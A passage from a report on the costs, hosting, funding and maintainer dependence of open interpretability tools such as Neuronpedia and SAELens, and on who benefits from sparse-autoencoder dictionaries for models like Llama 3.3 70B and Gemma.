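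A beginner can easily stop before this point. Goodfire calls the backlog of unchecked experiments "shallow" debt because it doesn't stop researchers from working on related questions, whereas unreviewed software makes later changes harder. This is a risk for newcomers, because nothing breaks when a feature's label is wrong, and the next experiment can build on that label.

### Hosts, maintainers and funders

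Newcomers who rely on free tools also depend on other people's decisions, starting with the choice of model. In November 2025, Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", using the dictionary that Goodfire had trained for layer 50. It added gpt-oss-20b in the same way, with dictionaries from the researcher Andy Arditi. Neuronpedia may host a model because users ask for it, but users still get only the layers for which someone has trained a dictionary.

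A host can also switch functions off or never offer them. On a 2025 copy of Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page, users have to ask the team to enable searching for features by text. Steering works only for models that Neuronpedia runs on its own servers. The rate limit matters little for a first look but slows a large study, though Lin says the faster engine lets the site raise the limit.

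Goodfire has already closed such a service, an API it released with the Llama dictionary to give the public access to the model and its features. By February 2026 it had retired both the API and the demonstration site, according to a notice on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The dictionary is a separate download, so a researcher who has it can continue on rented hardware. At 16 bits the model takes up about 140 gigabytes and needs two 80-gigabyte A100s, which together rent for $4.18 an hour. Twenty hours of work that needed no rented hardware through the API would now cost about $84.

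The main open tools rely on very few people. Lin runs Neuronpedia and built its engine, Hanna maintains circuit-tracer, and Chanin does most of the work on SAELens. Chanin has also released dictionaries for Gemma 4, helped write both benchmarks and audited one of them. His audit shows he is willing to publish unfavorable findings about his own work. But if he left, the field would lose the lead developer of its main training library and one of its most active testers.

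Neuronpedia began on small donations. The first was $2,500 through the funding site Manifund, and Lin appears to have received another $25,000 from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for the research version. By March 2025, Lin was also thanking AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All three funders support work on risks from AI, so if they came to see interpretability as less useful for safety, Neuronpedia could lose several sources of money at once.

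Anyone can now donate to Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, through the charity Ashgro. The only donor named on Decode's donation page is Chanin.

### What users can keep

Users would not lose everything if a host shut down or a maintainer stopped work, because the code and data are open. Decode publishes both under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A dictionary saved to disk would still work if nobody updated SAELens. People can upload their own dictionaries to Hugging Face, and SAELens can load them from there without anyone's approval.

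Storing all 4 terabytes of the data Neuronpedia published in March 2025 would cost about $200 a month on Runpod, but anyone running a private copy of the site can import just the parts they need. On a single machine, Neuronpedia supports one model server at a time, which is enough for most projects on one model. The server can run without a graphics card, though more slowly.

Lin reports that Claude Code built a new steering app from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, without any corrections.

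It is easier to keep old work usable with a copy than to replace the people who maintain the original. Each new model family may need new code for its layers, and someone has to train dictionaries, run the models for the dashboards and fix errors. Coding agents may have made Neuronpedia's code easier for outsiders to work on, but someone still has to pay for servers and review the changes.

### Who gains and who loses

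Students without graphics cards gain the most at the start. They can explore features, trace graphs and steer a model in a browser, which was hardly possible in 2023. If they go on to test what they find, a few dollars of rented GPU time is usually enough. They are more likely to lack experienced people who can tell them that a label looks wrong or a control is missing than to lack computing power. Someone in a training programme can ask a mentor, but someone working alone may have only a coding agent, which Goodfire describes as prone to optimism.

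Academic groups that want to use dictionaries to study something else have gained. For example, a group interested in how models handle grammar can start from Gemma Scope and spend its time on the linguistics. A group that wants to improve dictionaries is worse off than it was in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues could train one in under an hour and make a contribution by showing that its features were readable. Testing ten design changes at $1,000 each would cost $10,000. Chanin says even one test is prohibitively expensive for an independent researcher who isn't already confident of a clear result.

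For people who study models without dictionaries, the cost depends on how much of the model they need to cover. Training a dictionary for one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model costs about $18 by the earlier estimate. Training separate dictionaries for three sites in each of 26 layers would cost about $1,400, for only one width and one sparsity level. For a 27-billion-parameter model, running the first half of the model on 1 billion tokens would alone cost about $157 per dictionary.

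Training a dictionary is much cheaper if someone has published one for a related model. Tawfeek repaired each of the failed Gemma 4 dictionaries with about 25 million tokens, which would cost less than a dollar per layer at the rates for a 2-billion-parameter model. Without a related dictionary, researchers can still start with patching, probes or ICA to find out whether a layer contains anything that would justify training one.
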